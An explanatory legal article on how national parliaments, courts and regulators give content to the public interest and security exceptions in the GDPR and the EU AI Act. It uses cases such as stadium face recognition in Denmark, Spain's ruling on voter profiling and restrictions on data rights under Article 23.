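# How public interest and security exceptions in AI law are filled in after enactment

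## What are these exceptions, and who fills them in?

The European Union regulates personal data and artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through three laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, covers the use of personal data by companies and most public bodies. The Law Enforcement Directive, adopted with the GDPR in 2016, covers how police and criminal justice bodies use personal data in dealing with crime. The AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others. All three contain exceptions for purposes such as national security, fighting crime or "substantial public interest". EU lawmakers wrote many of these exceptions broadly and left some key phrases undefined, so national parliaments, courts and regulators supply much of their content once the law is in force.

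A city police force might want to run face recognition on its street cameras, comparing each passing face with a database of wanted people. The rules would differ depending on whether the force was looking for a foreign spy, looking for a robber or guarding a football stadium on match day, even if it used the same cameras and software each time.

### Four kinds of exception

An exclusion from scope exempts an activity from all of a law's rules. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, for example, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a spy agency, a police force or a private contractor. This is the current wording, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

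A derogation permits, on stated conditions, what the law otherwise forbids. Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, that is, recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features without significant delay. The ban applies "unless and in so far as such use is strictly necessary" for one of a short list of objectives. The rest of the Act still applies under a derogation, so a judge or regulator can check whether the police met the conditions.

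Article 23 of the GDPR provides that EU or national law "may restrict by way of a legislative measure" a person's rights, such as the right to see their own data, or a body's duties under the GDPR. The restriction has to protect something on a list that includes national security, public security and the prosecution of crime. A tax office that refuses to show a suspect the file on an open investigation would normally rely on such a law.

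An opening clause lets or requires member states to add their own rules to an EU regulation. Under Article 9(4) of the GDPR, states "may maintain or introduce further conditions, including limitations" on the use of genetic, biometric and health data. In its early analysis, *Articles in the GDPR containing flexibilities allowing for divergencies in implementation*, the European network of digital rights groups EDRi argued that states may use this clause to tighten the GDPR's rules but not to relax them.

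One provision can belong to two of these kinds. Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids the use of special categories of data, such as health data, political opinions and biometric data that identify someone. Article 9(2)(g) lifts that ban for reasons of substantial public interest, but only on the basis of EU or national law. It is a derogation for the hospital or political party that uses the data and an opening clause for the parliament that writes the law. The AI Act's rule on real-time identification is also both, because Article 5(5) lets each member state decide whether its police may use the derogation and for which of the listed objectives.

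The kind of exception also determines what happens if nobody fills it in. If a member state passes no law on real-time identification, its police remain under the full ban. If no EU or national law invokes substantial public interest, nobody can rely on that ground, and without a measure under Article 23 people keep their full GDPR rights. An exclusion from scope, however, needs no further law to take effect. If a parliament never legislates on face recognition by its intelligence service, that service is still outside the AI Act, under whatever other national law exists. Vague wording in an exclusion therefore helps the authority immediately, while vague wording in a derogation that depends on national law helps it only if a parliament passes that law and repeats the vagueness.

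### Why a regulation still leaves room for national law

The EU legislates mainly by regulation and directive. A regulation applies directly in every member state, without a national law to carry it over. A directive sets a result, and each state must transpose it by writing its own law to reach that result. The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations, but the Law Enforcement Directive has to be transposed, so a police officer who wants to know what the force may do with face data looks first at a national statute.

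The EU chose a regulation for general data protection because a directive had failed to produce uniform law. EDRi recounts that a 2002 review for the European Commission found "a large number of significant differences" between the national laws that transposed the 1995 directive. The GDPR replaced that directive but still contains dozens of opening clauses. Some cover subjects that national law already governs, such as labour and social security, where the rules differ from country to country. Some states require certain bodies to record a person's religion, while others forbid it. Public bodies act under national statutes, so a rule on what data a ministry may use almost has to be in national law.

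EDRi considered such clauses mostly harmless and worried more about others. It called substantial public interest a "broad undefined concept" and warned that one state could use it to authorise the collection of sensitive data, online and across borders, for reasons that other states reject. EDRi campaigns for privacy and was predicting how governments could use the clause, so its warning is better evidence about the wording than about later practice.

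The AI Act, which the Council of the EU and the European Parliament adopted in 2024, excludes national security. Its preamble justifies the exclusion by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. EU law does regulate public security, which is the protection of people and order against threats.

The EU treaties also limit where some of the AI Act's police rules apply. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide to the Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans on police use of remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and individual crime prediction are based on the EU's power over data protection, and the other bans on its power over the internal market. Denmark, and in some circumstances Ireland, are exempt from these police rules under treaty opt-outs.

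### The limits in Article 52(1) of the Charter

The Charter of Fundamental Rights is the EU's bill of rights and has the same legal force as the treaties. It protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Any exception in the GDPR or the AI Act that limits a Charter right must meet the conditions that Article 52(1) sets for all such limits.

The limit must have a basis in law. An internal police memo is not enough, and the law must be clear enough for people to foresee roughly when it will affect them. The limit must also respect the essence of the right, the core that no public aim can justify taking away. In 2015, in a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, the Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. Few laws fail that test, and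 most disputes are about necessity and proportionality. The measure must serve a recognised aim of general interest or protect the rights of others, be needed for that aim, and restrict rights no more than the aim justifies. For the police force with the cameras, the questions are whether officers could find the robber by watching the footage themselves, and whether one arrest justifies scanning the faces of everyone who crosses the square.

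EU lawmakers apply the test to their own legislation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the digital omnibus, adds a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. In the preamble, lawmakers acknowledge that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argue that the interference is lawful because it is "prescribed by law", is proportionate, and leaves the essence of both freedoms intact. They cite the ban's narrow limits, such as the restriction to realistic depictions and the exemption for consent. The Court of Justice could disagree with their assessment.

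The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. A national measure under an opening clause, a derogation or Article 23 always has to pass the test in Article 52(1). An activity that really lies outside EU law does not, so people affected by it have to rely on their national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court in Strasbourg.

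### Who can give an exception content

Parliaments have the largest share of this work, because Article 9(2)(g) and Article 23 of the GDPR and Article 5(5) of the AI Act all call for a law. A parliament can write the law itself or, as in Italy, authorise the government to do so by decree. According to the consultancy noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), the Italian government approved a draft decree on police use of AI on 10 June 2026, obtained opinions from parliamentary committees and the data protection authority, and gave final approval on 4 August. Although such opinions do not bind a government, the final version added minimum requirements for the database against which police compare recorded faces, including duties to delete data.

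EU lawmakers can also define a phrase they once left open. The GDPR does not define "substantial public interest", but the preamble to the omnibus states that "Bias detection and correction constitute a substantial public interest". A new Article 4a of the AI Act accordingly allows companies and public bodies to use special categories of data to find and correct discrimination in AI systems, where strictly necessary and under listed safeguards. This gives the term one definite meaning in every member state.

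Courts become involved when someone challenges a national law or the way an authority uses it. A national court must refuse to apply a national law that conflicts with directly applicable EU law. If the court is unsure what the EU provision means, it can ask the Court of Justice, and a court whose rulings cannot be appealed normally must. The Court of Justice decides only the questions brought to it, so a vague clause can stay vague for years if nobody sues.

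The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes guidelines on the AI Act's prohibited practices. These do not bind courts or national authorities, but they carry weight. The Bundesnetzagentur bases its own overview of the prohibitions on them, and under the amended Article 99, member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set penalties. The Commission can also supplement or amend parts of the Act through binding "delegated acts", but only under the articles the Act lists for this purpose. The list does not include the national security exclusion in Article 2(3) or the prohibitions in Article 5, so the Commission can issue guidelines on real-time face recognition but cannot make binding rules on it by itself.

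| Who | By what means | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU legislature | Regulation or directive | Regulation: everyone it covers; directive: the member states |
| National parliament | Statute | Everyone in that state, unless EU law overrides it |
| National government | Decree, within the powers that parliament or the constitution grants | As for a statute, within those powers |
| National court | Judgment | The parties; the effect on other courts varies by country |
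| Court of Justice | Interpretation or annulment of EU law | Courts and authorities in all member states |
| Data protection authority | Orders and fines; opinions on draft laws | The body that receives the order; opinions bind nobody |
| European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these authorities together | Guidelines; decisions in disputes between authorities | Guidelines bind nobody; decisions bind the authorities in the dispute |
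| Market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act nationally | Orders and fines | The company or public body concerned |
| European Commission | Guidelines | Nobody |

### The AI Act's structure and timetable

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes how the Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places. The second covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, credit scoring and remote biometric identification that falls outside the ban. These are lawful if the system and its users meet requirements such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. At the third level, the Act requires little more than transparency, and it leaves the remaining uses almost unregulated.

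The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates, and the omnibus of July 2026 moved several of them. The EU postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and guidance were late and many states were slow to set up their authorities. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* puts the delay at 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The omnibus did not change the 2025 dates or the general date of 2 August 2026, as the consolidated article in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows.

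| Applies from | Rules | Date before the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Scope, definitions and prohibited practices, including the police exceptions | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI models, governance, most rules on penalties | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | All other rules without a date of their own | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | New |
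| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for biometrics and policing | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the requirements start, they apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. As of December 2026, the ban on real-time identification and its exceptions have been in force for 22 months, but the detailed requirements for the same technology will not apply for another year.

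### The spy, the robber and the stadium

If a police force is hunting a foreign spy purely to protect the state, the AI Act does not apply. Neither does the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive, which both exclude activities outside the scope of EU law. But espionage is also a crime, so if the officers are collecting evidence for a prosecution, their work looks like law enforcement. Annex II of the AI Act does not list espionage among the offences for which police may use real-time identification to look for a suspect. The same search could therefore be outside the Act or forbidden by it, depending on how the force describes its purpose. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), published on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law and that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice.

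A police force cannot keep the cameras outside the Act by citing the spy case and then use them for other work. Under recital 24, the part of the preamble that explains the national security exclusion, a system that police use for law enforcement, even temporarily, comes within the Act. A system sold for both national security and law enforcement is covered from the start, although its use for national security stays outside the Act.

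Catching a robber is law enforcement, so the AI Act applies together with the national law that transposes the Law Enforcement Directive. Police may use live recognition only if the member state has passed a law allowing it and the offence is serious enough. Annex II, which lists the qualifying offences, includes organised or armed robbery but not ordinary pickpocketing. If detectives run the software on recorded footage the next day, this is later remote biometric identification, which the AI Act treats as high-risk but does not ban. The Act's requirements for that use start on 2 December 2027, and a force with an older system may have until August 2030. Until then, the limits come mainly from national police data law. Police cannot avoid the ban on live use by slightly delaying the feed, because the definition of real-time use in Article 3 includes "limited short delays".

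The stadium is a publicly accessible space even though spectators need a ticket; the preamble adopted by the Council names stadiums as an example. Guarding it against violence is public security, which the Act counts as law enforcement when the police or someone acting on their behalf does it. The police could use live recognition to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, but not as a routine precaution at every match. If the football club runs the cameras for its own purposes, such as keeping out fans it has banned, the police prohibition does not apply. Under Article 5, such uses remain subject to Article 9 of the GDPR, so the club needs either the explicit consent of everyone it scans or another ground in that article, most likely a law that treats safety at matches as a substantial public interest.

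## What did national laws make of "substantial public interest" in the GDPR?

Denmark, the Netherlands and Ireland have applied the "substantial public interest" ground in Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR differently. A Danish football club has scanned its spectators for banned fans since 2019, because Denmark's data protection authority accepted that this served a substantial public interest. The Dutch authority formally warned a supermarket that ran a similar system at its entrance. An Irish club could not use this ground until a minister made regulations for the purpose.

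### The conditions in Article 9(2)(g)

Article 9(2)(g) lifts the ban on using special categories of data where "processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest". The EU or national law that authorises the processing must be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection, and provide "suitable and specific measures" to protect the people concerned. The legislature is responsible for meeting these conditions, and the hospital, club or ministry that relies on the law has to show that it needs the data.

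The word "substantial" sets a higher bar than Article 6 of the GDPR, which allows the use of ordinary personal data for any task in the public interest that has a basis in law. It is unclear how much higher, and the language versions differ a little. The Spanish text requires an "essential" public interest, and the Danish text refers to important interests of society. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *What are the substantial public interest conditions?* that the interest must be "real and of substance" and that an organisation's commercial interests are not enough. It suggests considering how much people benefit and how many of them do.

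The legal basis need not be an act of parliament. In its draft guidelines on scientific research, the EDPB (2026) notes that a decree or other public legal provision can support work in the public interest under Article 6, if it is clear enough for people to foresee its effects. For sensitive data, Spain requires a statute, while Ireland leaves the matter to ministerial regulations.

The requirements of proportionality and respect for the essence of the right repeat the Charter test. The UK, which had left the EU by then, removed the reference to the essence of the right at the end of 2023, according to the amendment notes to the British version of Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*. In 2025 Parliament also allowed "relevant international law" to serve as the legal basis in place of domestic law.

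### What the Court of Justice and the EDPB have added

The Court of Justice does not appear to have defined "substantial public interest" by December 2026. It came close in 2019, in a French case about search results that revealed sensitive facts about people. The Court told search engines to consider the reasons of substantial public interest in Article 9(2)(g) when deciding whether a link was strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. It left them to decide case by case and gave no general standard.

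In other cases the Court has readily accepted a government's aim and then closely examined whether the measure was necessary. Two of these cases did not depend on what "substantial" means. In 2021 the Court agreed that Latvia could pursue road safety, but not by disclosing drivers' penalty points to anyone who asked. In 2022 it agreed that Lithuania could fight corruption, but not by publishing the names of officials' partners online. It added that such names can reveal a person's sexual orientation and so count as sensitive data.

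The EDPB's draft guidelines take the requirements of essence and proportionality from the Lithuanian judgment and offer no definition either. Under the guidelines, researchers must be able to show that the national law covers the planned project and that the measures the law requires are in place. They may have to add safeguards if the project creates risks that the legislature did not anticipate. The EDPB lists laws from Denmark, Finland, France, Germany and other countries that permit research with sensitive data under a neighbouring ground, Article 9(2)(j), but says it has not reviewed them.

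EU lawmakers declared in the AI omnibus that correcting bias is a substantial public interest, but national law has to settle most other uses of the term. Hickman and Gabel's *GDPR Guide to National Implementation*, a survey from the law firm White & Case that still counts the UK as a member state, found that most countries had no specific requirements for this ground. Six countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, specified types of processing they considered to be in the public interest. Eleven, including Denmark, the Netherlands and the UK, added conditions, which varied widely. In the remaining countries, an organisation has to look for its authority in the law governing its field, such as health or schools.

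### The UK's list of 23 conditions

The UK passed its *Data Protection Act 2018* while it was still an EU member state, and it has kept the Act's list of permitted purposes. The list, in Part 2 of Schedule 1, contains 23 conditions, which range from counselling and insurance to anti-doping tests. An organisation whose purpose fits none of them must find another ground in Article 9, such as explicit consent.

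The conditions can be detailed. Paragraph 8, on equality, lets an employer use data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation to check whether it treats different groups equally. The employer may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person, or in a way likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. A person can also require the employer, in writing, to stop using their data within a reasonable period.

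Some conditions leave open what counts as a substantial public interest, which the list was meant to settle. According to the ICO's table of the conditions, Parliament treated 12 of the 23 purposes, including fraud prevention and the publication of court judgments, as always being in the substantial public interest. For the other 11, the organisation has to show that its processing is "necessary for reasons of substantial public interest", a phrase the Act does not define. The widest of these is paragraph 6, which covers any function a person has under "an enactment or rule of law" and any function of a government department. Since public bodies mostly act under statutes, paragraph 6 works much like a general clause for the state.

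The main safeguard that the conditions share is an "appropriate policy document", a short paper that explains how the organisation complies with data protection principles and when it deletes the data. One document can cover several purposes. The organisation must give it to the ICO on request but does not have to publish it, so the people concerned may never see it.

The insurance condition supports EDRi's warning that one state could authorise uses that others reject. Paragraph 20 allows genetic and health data to be used for insurance purposes where the substantial public interest requires it. Hickman and Gabel report that Greece prohibits using genetic data for health and life insurance.

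### Germany's general clause

Section 22 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act repeats the GDPR's phrase. The original version allowed public bodies to use sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest. activeMind.legal's *Processing of special categories of personal data* lists several equally broad purposes in that version, such as preventing a substantial threat to public security and protecting the common good. An amendment in November 2019 let private bodies rely on substantial public interest too. The processing must be urgently necessary, whereas the GDPR requires only that it be necessary.

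Germany also added a balancing test. In the English version of section 22 in DATUREX's *Processing of special categories of personal data*, a body may proceed only if its interests in using the data "override the interests of the data subject". The body weighs these interests itself and needs no prior approval of the result. Section 22 also requires safeguards and gives examples, such as encryption, access limits and staff training, but the measures become specific only when the body chooses them.

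In March 2023, in a dispute over live-streamed school lessons, the Court of Justice considered a data protection law of the German state of Hesse that allowed the use of employees' data where necessary for the employment relationship. Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt "more specific rules" for employment, and the Court held that a clause like Hesse's does not count as such a rule if it only restates the GDPR's general conditions. The ruling does not settle whether section 22 complies with the GDPR, because Article 9(2)(g) is a different opening clause and section 22 adds the balancing test. But Article 9(2)(g) also requires specific content from national law, so anyone challenging section 22 could raise the same objection.

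### Ireland's regulations for single purposes

Ireland's Act allows sensitive data to be used for reasons of substantial public interest only where ministers authorise it by regulation under section 51, which the Law Reform Commission's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) reproduces with notes. Each set of regulations must identify "the substantial public interest concerned" and the measures that protect people. The minister must consult the Irish data protection authority first and consider the risks and likely benefits to the people concerned.

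The Irish model follows Article 9(2)(g) more closely than the British or German one, since the regulations have to name both the interest and the safeguards. But ministers have seldom used the power. The notes to section 51 list two sets of regulations. The first, from November 2024, came more than six years after the Act and was for a tribunal of inquiry into the Defence Forces. The second, from July 2025, was for an inquiry into the use of sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug, in women who could become pregnant. Other sections of the Act cover some common uses of sensitive data, such as those by hospitals and insurers, but an organisation with a purpose that Parliament had not foreseen would have had to wait for regulations.

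### Denmark's permits and the Brøndby stadium

Denmark also repeats the GDPR's general phrase, but companies and other private bodies, unlike public authorities, need the regulator's permission to rely on it. The football club Brøndby IF was the first company to get permission for face recognition, according to EDRi's *Danish DPA approves Automated Facial Recognition*. The club wanted to use cameras that scanned the public area in front of the stadium entrances to recognise people on its ban list.

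The Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, granted the permission on 24 May 2019 with nine conditions (*Tilladelse til behandling af biometriske data ved brug af automatisk ansigtsgenkendelse*, 2019). The club may not store data on anyone whose face does not match the ban list, and it must delete the matches immediately after each game. It must put up signs about the system and may ban people only on objective and proportionate grounds. The cameras must run on a separate network that is not exposed to the internet, and staff need two-factor authentication to log in. The permission has no end date, but Datatilsynet can revise the conditions and reserved the right to reconsider the matter if someone complains.

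These measures are far more specific than anything in section 22 of the German Act. Datatilsynet cited Article 9(2)(g) and the Danish rule in its permission but did not explain why keeping banned fans out of a stadium is a substantial enough public interest. Proportionality is also open to dispute. Biometric Update's *Danish football stadium deploys Panasonic facial recognition to improve fan safety* gives an average attendance of 14,000 and a ban list of up to 100 people. Even if everyone on the list turned up, the cameras would scan about 140 people for each banned fan.

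Datatilsynet later extended Brøndby's permission to mobile face recognition at other stadiums, after the club reported in November 2022 that banned fans were getting into away games and committing violence there. The authority reasoned that the original grounds applied equally and that the system would scan few supporters of the home team (*Brøndby IF har fået lov til udvidet brug af ansigtsgenkendelse*, 2023). It also let the club add security camera pictures of rule-breakers to the system, so that staff could stop them at their next visit. FC Copenhagen received a similar permission after applying in April 2024, according to Biometric Update's *FC Copenhagen will use facial recognition to stop violent football fans*. In September 2025 Datatilsynet gave a general authorisation to the clubs of the Superliga, the top Danish league, for the 2025/2026 season, according to Chambers' *Sports Law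 2026* (2026).

### The Dutch clause on biometric security

Article 29 of the Dutch GDPR implementation act, a short clause that applies only to biometric data, lifts the ban on processing such data where the processing is necessary for authentication or security purposes. Read literally, it could cover almost any fingerprint lock or camera at a shop door.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reads it much more narrowly. In 2020 it fined a company €725,000 for recording employees' fingerprints to track attendance, because the company had no need for biometrics that could justify an exception. Later that year it publicised its formal warning to the supermarket. The shop had compared the face of everyone who entered with a database of people it had banned, saying it wanted to protect customers and staff and prevent shoplifting. The regulator pointed to the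 government's own example of a justified use, security at a nuclear power plant, and said preventing shoplifting was far less important.

The supermarket and the Brøndby stadium used nearly the same method, a ban list and a camera at the entrance. Crowd violence is a more serious danger than shoplifting, which may justify some of the difference in how the two were treated. But Danish law requires the regulator to decide before the cameras are turned on, while a Dutch shop owner makes the first assessment alone and may learn only afterwards that it was wrong.

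### Voter data and the Spanish judgment

Data that reveals political opinions is one of the GDPR's special categories. Recital 56, in the regulation's preamble, states that political parties may compile such data where "the operation of the democratic system" in a member state requires it, if there are appropriate safeguards. In December 2018 Spain's parliament turned this into a new Article 58 bis of the electoral law. The article's first paragraph declared that parties' collection of political opinions "in the framework of their electoral activities" was in the public interest only if they offered "adequate safeguards".

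The Spanish Ombudsman, a public official who can challenge statutes, brought the paragraph before the Constitutional Court on 5 March 2019. The court's judgment, *STC 76/2019, de 22 de mayo de 2019* (2019), sets out the arguments. The Ombudsman objected that the paragraph referred only to a general "public interest", while the GDPR requires an essential one. The Ombudsman also argued that parliament had not described the safeguards or named anyone to set them. Parties could carry out "electoral activities" at any time, not only during a campaign, and the paragraph left open where they could collect the data and whether they could pass it on. The original amendment had some limits, including an impact assessment for detailed voter profiling on social media, but parliament dropped them before the final vote.

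The government's lawyer defended the paragraph as a response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused the Facebook data of millions of people. He argued that the aim was plainly to improve elections, and that the safeguards already existed in the GDPR and Spain's data protection act. The Spanish data protection authority also spelled them out in a circular, but did so two days after the Ombudsman filed the challenge.

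The Court struck the paragraph down on 22 May 2019, four days before local and European elections. The ruling was unanimous, according to Minsait's *The End of Ideological Profiles in Electoral Propaganda?* (2019). The judges found that parliament had failed to state a definite purpose, set clear limits on the processing or provide the safeguards itself. Voters could not learn from a reference to the public interest why parties needed their opinions. The regulator's circular could not make up for these failings, because the Spanish constitution requires a statute to regulate limits on fundamental rights.

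Formally, the Court applied the constitution and left the ordinary courts to decide whether the paragraph was compatible with the GDPR, but it used the GDPR to interpret the constitutional right. In its reading, Article 9(2)(g) lets states choose the public interest but gives any state that authorises the use of sensitive data a concrete duty to lay down safeguards. The judgment is binding only in Spain, but any court deciding whether a national law is specific enough could follow the same reasoning.

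The Ombudsman had not challenged the second paragraph of Article 58 bis, so it survived. It allows parties to use personal data from websites and other public sources during election periods. Parties cannot profile voters' politics on the basis of consent alone, because Spanish law does not allow consent alone to justify processing whose main purpose is to identify someone's ideology.

The British rule on parties would probably satisfy the Spanish test better. Paragraph 22 of Schedule 1 covers only registered political parties and only data on political opinions. It lists campaigning, fund-raising, surveys and case-work as political activities. Voters can object in writing, and a party may not use the data in a way likely to cause substantial damage or distress. However, the list is still open-ended, because the paragraph says "political activities include".

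Ireland's rules are closer to the Spanish paragraph. Section 48 of the Irish Act lets parties, candidates and office-holders compile data on political opinions during electoral activities if they take suitable and specific measures. Another section lists examples, but the parties choose among them. For ordinary data such as names and addresses, politicians went further. At a committee meeting of the Oireachtas (2018), the Irish parliament, a member proposed that writing to voters should automatically count as a task in the public interest, and the final Act contains a rule to that effect. The politicians who wrote these rules would also be using them. McDonagh and Donnelly (2020), in *Putting the Fox in Charge?*, compared the Irish and British provisions and argued that the EDPB should be more closely involved, because the GDPR leaves states such wide discretion over political parties.

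### Lists and general clauses compared

National approaches differ most in who decides whether a purpose counts as a substantial public interest. The case of a football club that wants to scan for banned fans shows this difference.

| Country | Who decides that the interest is substantial | Where the safeguards come from | What the club would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Parliament for 12 conditions; the organisation for 11 | The Act and a policy document | A matching condition, probably the one on preventing unlawful acts, and proof of substantial public interest |
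| Germany | The organisation | Its own choice from examples in the Act | A finding of urgent need that outweighs the fans' interests |
| Ireland | A minister, after consultation | The regulations | New regulations |
| Denmark | The regulator, for private bodies | The permission | A permission |
| Netherlands | Parliament, for biometric security; the organisation judges necessity | Mostly the GDPR's general rules | A security need serious enough for the regulator |

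A list makes the law more predictable. A British voter can find out from paragraph 22 which organisations may record her opinions and how to stop them, while a German who reads section 22 learns only that a body may use his data if it considers its reasons strong enough. The British law loses most of this advantage under paragraph 6, because a citizen would have to know each public body's statutory functions to predict what it might do.

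General clauses work better when a purpose is new. A German charity with an urgent and unforeseen need for health data can use it at once, though a court may later disagree. In Ireland, the charity would need a minister to act first. The UK falls in between, because ministers can add conditions to the list by regulation, with Parliament's approval.

Lists also have to be updated. Paragraph 23 of the British schedule allows elected representatives to use sensitive data when they help constituents, and it names each kind of representative. When Parliament created mayors for a new type of local authority in 2023, it had to add them to the list. Ireland needed separate regulations for each of its two inquiries. A general clause needs few amendments, but regulators and courts have to interpret it case by case, as the Dutch authority did with a fine and a warning.

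Denmark began with a general clause and has moved towards a list. Like an entry in the British schedule, the authorisation for the Superliga clubs names a purpose, the organisations that may pursue it and the conditions they must meet. Parliament wrote the British entries, but in Denmark the regulator decided that face recognition at football matches was in the substantial public interest and also supervises the clubs that use the technology.

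## How specific are national restrictions on data rights under Article 23?

Most national laws that restrict data rights are far less specific than Article 23 of the GDPR requires. A study for the European Commission found that most member states had such laws at the end of 2019, but that few of the laws contained the safeguards Article 23 lists. In the UK, campaigners challenged one restriction in court, and the government needed three versions and almost six years to put the safeguards into the law itself.

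Article 23 determines how far the law may stop people from learning what an organisation does with their data or from objecting to it. It applies to data of any kind, whereas Article 9(2)(g) determines whether an organisation may use sensitive data at all.

### Rights, aims and the eight items

Article 23(1) allows EU or national law to restrict the rights in Articles 12 to 22, including the rights to know who is using one's data and why, to see the data, to have it corrected or erased, and to object to its use. Such a law can also release an organisation from its duty under Article 34 to warn people about a data breach, and from the general principles in Article 5 as far as they correspond to the same rights. People keep their other rights, such as the right to complain to a data protection authority, according to the EDPB's consultation draft of *Guidelines 10/2020 on restrictions under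 Article 23 GDPR* (2020).

A restriction under Article 23 must respect the essence of the rights, be necessary and proportionate, and serve at least one of ten aims. These include national security, defence, public security, the fight against crime, the independence of the courts, the discipline of regulated professions such as medicine, the protection of other people's rights, and the enforcement of civil claims. The list is closed, but it includes "other important objectives of general public interest", with taxation, public health and social security as examples. British courts have accepted immigration control under this heading, although the GDPR does not mention it there. According to the EDPB, an authority cannot restrict people's rights merely because complying with them costs money.

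Article 23 lists national security as a ground for restricting data rights, even though the GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, such as those concerning national security. The GDPR still applies to a bank that reports a customer's transfers to an intelligence service, so the bank needs a law under Article 23 before it can refuse to tell the customer. In Case C-33/22, about an Austrian parliamentary inquiry, the Court of Justice had to distinguish activities outside the GDPR from those that it covers but that Article 23 allows a law to restrict.

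Article 23(2) lists eight matters on which a law restricting data rights must contain "specific provisions at least, where relevant". The 1995 directive allowed similar restrictions but had no such list.

| Item | What the EDPB's draft asks for |
|---|---|
| (a) Purposes of the processing | A reason that the people affected can understand, and a clear idea of when the restriction applies |
| (b) Categories of data | A mention of any special categories, such as health data |
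| (c) Scope | Which rights the law restricts, and how far |
| (d) Safeguards against abuse or unlawful access | Technical and organisational measures, and possibly a periodic review of each decision |
| (e) Who may use the restriction | The organisation or type of organisation, so that people know whom to approach later |
| (f) Storage periods | For example, the duration of the processing plus extra time for possible litigation |
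| (g) Risks to people's rights | An assessment from the point of view of the people affected, including vulnerable groups |
| (h) The right to be informed of the restriction | Notice to the people affected, unless it would defeat the purpose |

Under Article 23, a law that lets a tax office withhold an investigation file from a suspect would have to name the office, the kinds of data and the rights it restricts, not just mention taxation. It would also have to provide for someone to tell the suspect once secrecy is no longer needed.

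### What the Court of Justice has demanded

Even before the GDPR, the Court of Justice required restrictions on data rights to be made by a proper law. In *Bara* (2015), a Romanian case under the 1995 directive, the tax authority had passed people's income data to the health insurance fund without telling them. The details of the transfer were in an agreement that the two bodies had not officially published. The Court held that Romania had not lawfully restricted the right to be informed. The English High Court describes the ruling in *The3Million v Home Secretary* (2023), a judgment on the British immigration exemption.

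The Court applied its case law to Article 23 in October 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, a group of cases about French and Belgian laws on storing communications data. It held that any law imposing restrictions must meet the specific requirements of paragraph 2, and that states may depart from data protection only as far as strictly necessary. It therefore rejected national rules requiring internet access and hosting providers to store their users' personal data generally and indiscriminately. The Court also required restrictions to be set out in clear and precise rules that are binding in national law and include effective safeguards against abuse.

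In February 2022, the Court of Justice applied the same approach to taxation, one of the aims that Article 23 names. In Case C-175/20, the Latvian tax authority had asked a classified advertising website for data about people selling cars. The Court held that the authority could not depart from the GDPR without a clear, precise and foreseeable law allowing it to do so. People had to be able to identify the circumstances in which the law could restrict their rights. A tax authority's general task of collecting tax is therefore not enough to justify departing from the GDPR.

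In 2023 the Court accepted that a German law older than the GDPR could count as a restriction under Article 23, but did not allow Germany to protect doctors' economic interests by making patients pay for the first copy of their medical records. In 2025 it considered Hungary's practice of demanding proof of surgery before correcting a person's gender in its refugee register. It held that Hungary could not restrict the right to correction by administrative practice, because Article 23 requires a legislative measure.

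These rulings establish that a restriction needs a binding and foreseeable law, and that paragraph 2 is mandatory. They are less clear about how much a parliament has to write under each of the eight items.

### The EDPB's guidelines and the objection to them

The EDPB tried to fill that gap with its *Guidelines 10/2020 on restrictions under Article 23 GDPR* (2021). The final version, dated 13 October 2021 on the EDPB's page, followed a consultation draft of December 2020. Both versions require the law to be clear enough for people to know when an organisation may restrict their rights. The law firm Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Restrictions on Data Subject Rights Under GDPR* explains "foreseeable" as "obvious" to those affected, which is stricter than the Court's wording.

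Foreseeability also affects how long a restriction may last. Under the EDPB draft, a law that protects court proceedings need not have an end date, because courts always need that protection. A restriction for a public health emergency must end with the emergency, and it fails the foreseeability test if its length is vague or it applies retroactively. This was a current issue, since Hungary had postponed answers to some data requests by emergency decree earlier in 2020.

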